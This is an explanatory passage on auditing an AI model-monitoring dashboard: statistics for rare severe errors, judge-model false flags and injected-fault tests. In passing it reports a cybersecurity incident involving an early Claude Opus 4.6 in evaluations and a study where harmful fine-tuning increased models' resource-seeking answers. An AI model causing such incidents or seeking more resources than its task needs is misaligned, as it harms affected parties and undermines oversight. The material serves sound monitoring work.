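A critical value is a blood result so extreme that the patient may be in immediate danger, such as a very high potassium level. Laboratories treat it more urgently than an ordinary flag and contact the doctor at once, even after a single such result.

A dashboard needs the same treatment for rare, severe events that call for action without a rerun, such as data leaks. If the baseline averaged one leak a day, up to three leaks in a day would fall within limits set at the central 95% and count as normal.

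Ordinary test sets are also too small to reveal rare, severe errors. If a model makes such an error in one conversation in 10,000, a daily test of 400 prompts will catch one on about 4% of days. Even after 30 days and 12,000 prompts without an error, the true rate could still be as high as one in 4,000 at the 95% confidence level. The team therefore has to search live conversations for these errors, within its privacy rules, and write extra tests for the situations it fears most.

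A rerun cannot confirm a rare event, because the model would almost certainly pass even if the fault is real. Someone should read the conversation instead, which requires an accurate first screen. If a judge model wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, it will produce ten false cases a day from 10,000 conversations, and the reviewer may soon start to skim.

One confirmed case is also a reason to look for others. In 2026, while searching evaluation transcripts for cybersecurity incidents involving internet access, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic notified those affected and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

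A team also does not need statistical limits when it knows the right answer. If a test has 400 questions and only 390 ran, the team should investigate even if 390 is within the normal range. This partly applies to the 2025 compiler fault, because engineers could compare the chips' output with a correct result. Mike Hearn, commenting on InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticises the apparent lack of automated unit tests for such code and Anthropic's plan to rely on more evaluations instead.

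### Auditing the dashboard

An audit measures how the dashboard responds to both healthy and faulty models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan, measured both for a set of behavioural tests. It began with an A/A test in which 40 configurations of two small models answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, the 95% intervals wrongly showed a difference in two of the 40 cases, as expected.

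Kaplan then created faults of known strength by training the models on 6,000 examples of medical advice, with the harmful share ranging from none to all. When one model reasoned before answering, as it does by default, its self-interest did not change detectably until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the version trained on 75% harmful advice gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than the version trained only on good advice. A team that tested only the default setting would have missed this change. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted clearly, but the average over all seven did not move.

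The audit also measured the smallest change each test could reliably detect. On self-interest, this was about 3 points with reasoning on, but 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. On harmful requests, which had only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points. A dashboard could show the smallest detectable change beside each metric, so that readers don't assume an unflagged model hasn't changed.

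On the example dashboard, the team can begin by replaying 200 healthy days that it did not use to set the limits. If it allows one false flag every 30 days, it should expect about seven in the replay. If the metrics are independent, any count from two to 12 is consistent with that rate, while 15 would suggest that the limits are too narrow or the baseline is wrong. Correlated metrics can produce a wider range.

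Next, the team injects faults. The easiest way is to alter past readings, as AI Stupid Level did for its canary. This tests the alert rule but assumes that the metric responds to the fault, which was untrue for most of Anthropic's six. To test the metrics as well, the team has to break a copy of the system that users cannot reach.

| Injected fault | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Subtract 3 points from past pass rates | Alert limits and delay |
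| Replace the model with a heavily compressed version | Questions and graders |
| Restore a prompt that caused a known regression | Range of tests |
| Send 1% of requests to a misconfigured server | Sensitivity to faults that affect few requests |
| Leave a session idle for over an hour, then resume it | Coverage of real use |

Compression is a convenient fault to test with because the team can vary its strength. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) found that storing a model's numbers in 3 bits lowered the judged quality of its answers, by an amount that depended on the model and the subject. With one 4-bit format, quality was indistinguishable from the original model's. Common technical measures such as perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, ranked the damage differently from judged quality, so a team that watched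 only those measures could misjudge a fault's effect on users.

For each fault, the team records how often the dashboard flags it and how many days that takes. A few trials give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the dashboard catches 24 faults out of 30, its true sensitivity could be from 61% to 92%. If it catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The team should count faults the dashboard never flags separately, because leaving them out would make the average delay look too short.

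If the dashboard misses a fault because the readings are noisy, the team can add questions or combine several days. If the metric did not move, the team needs a different test. Tightening the limits makes sense only if the metric moved clearly but stayed inside them. The team should then replay the healthy days with the new limits to count the added false alarms.

A quarterly audit would suit many teams, with an extra one after any major change to the model, the tests or the limits. Whenever the dashboard misses a real fault, the team should add it to the faults injected in every later audit.
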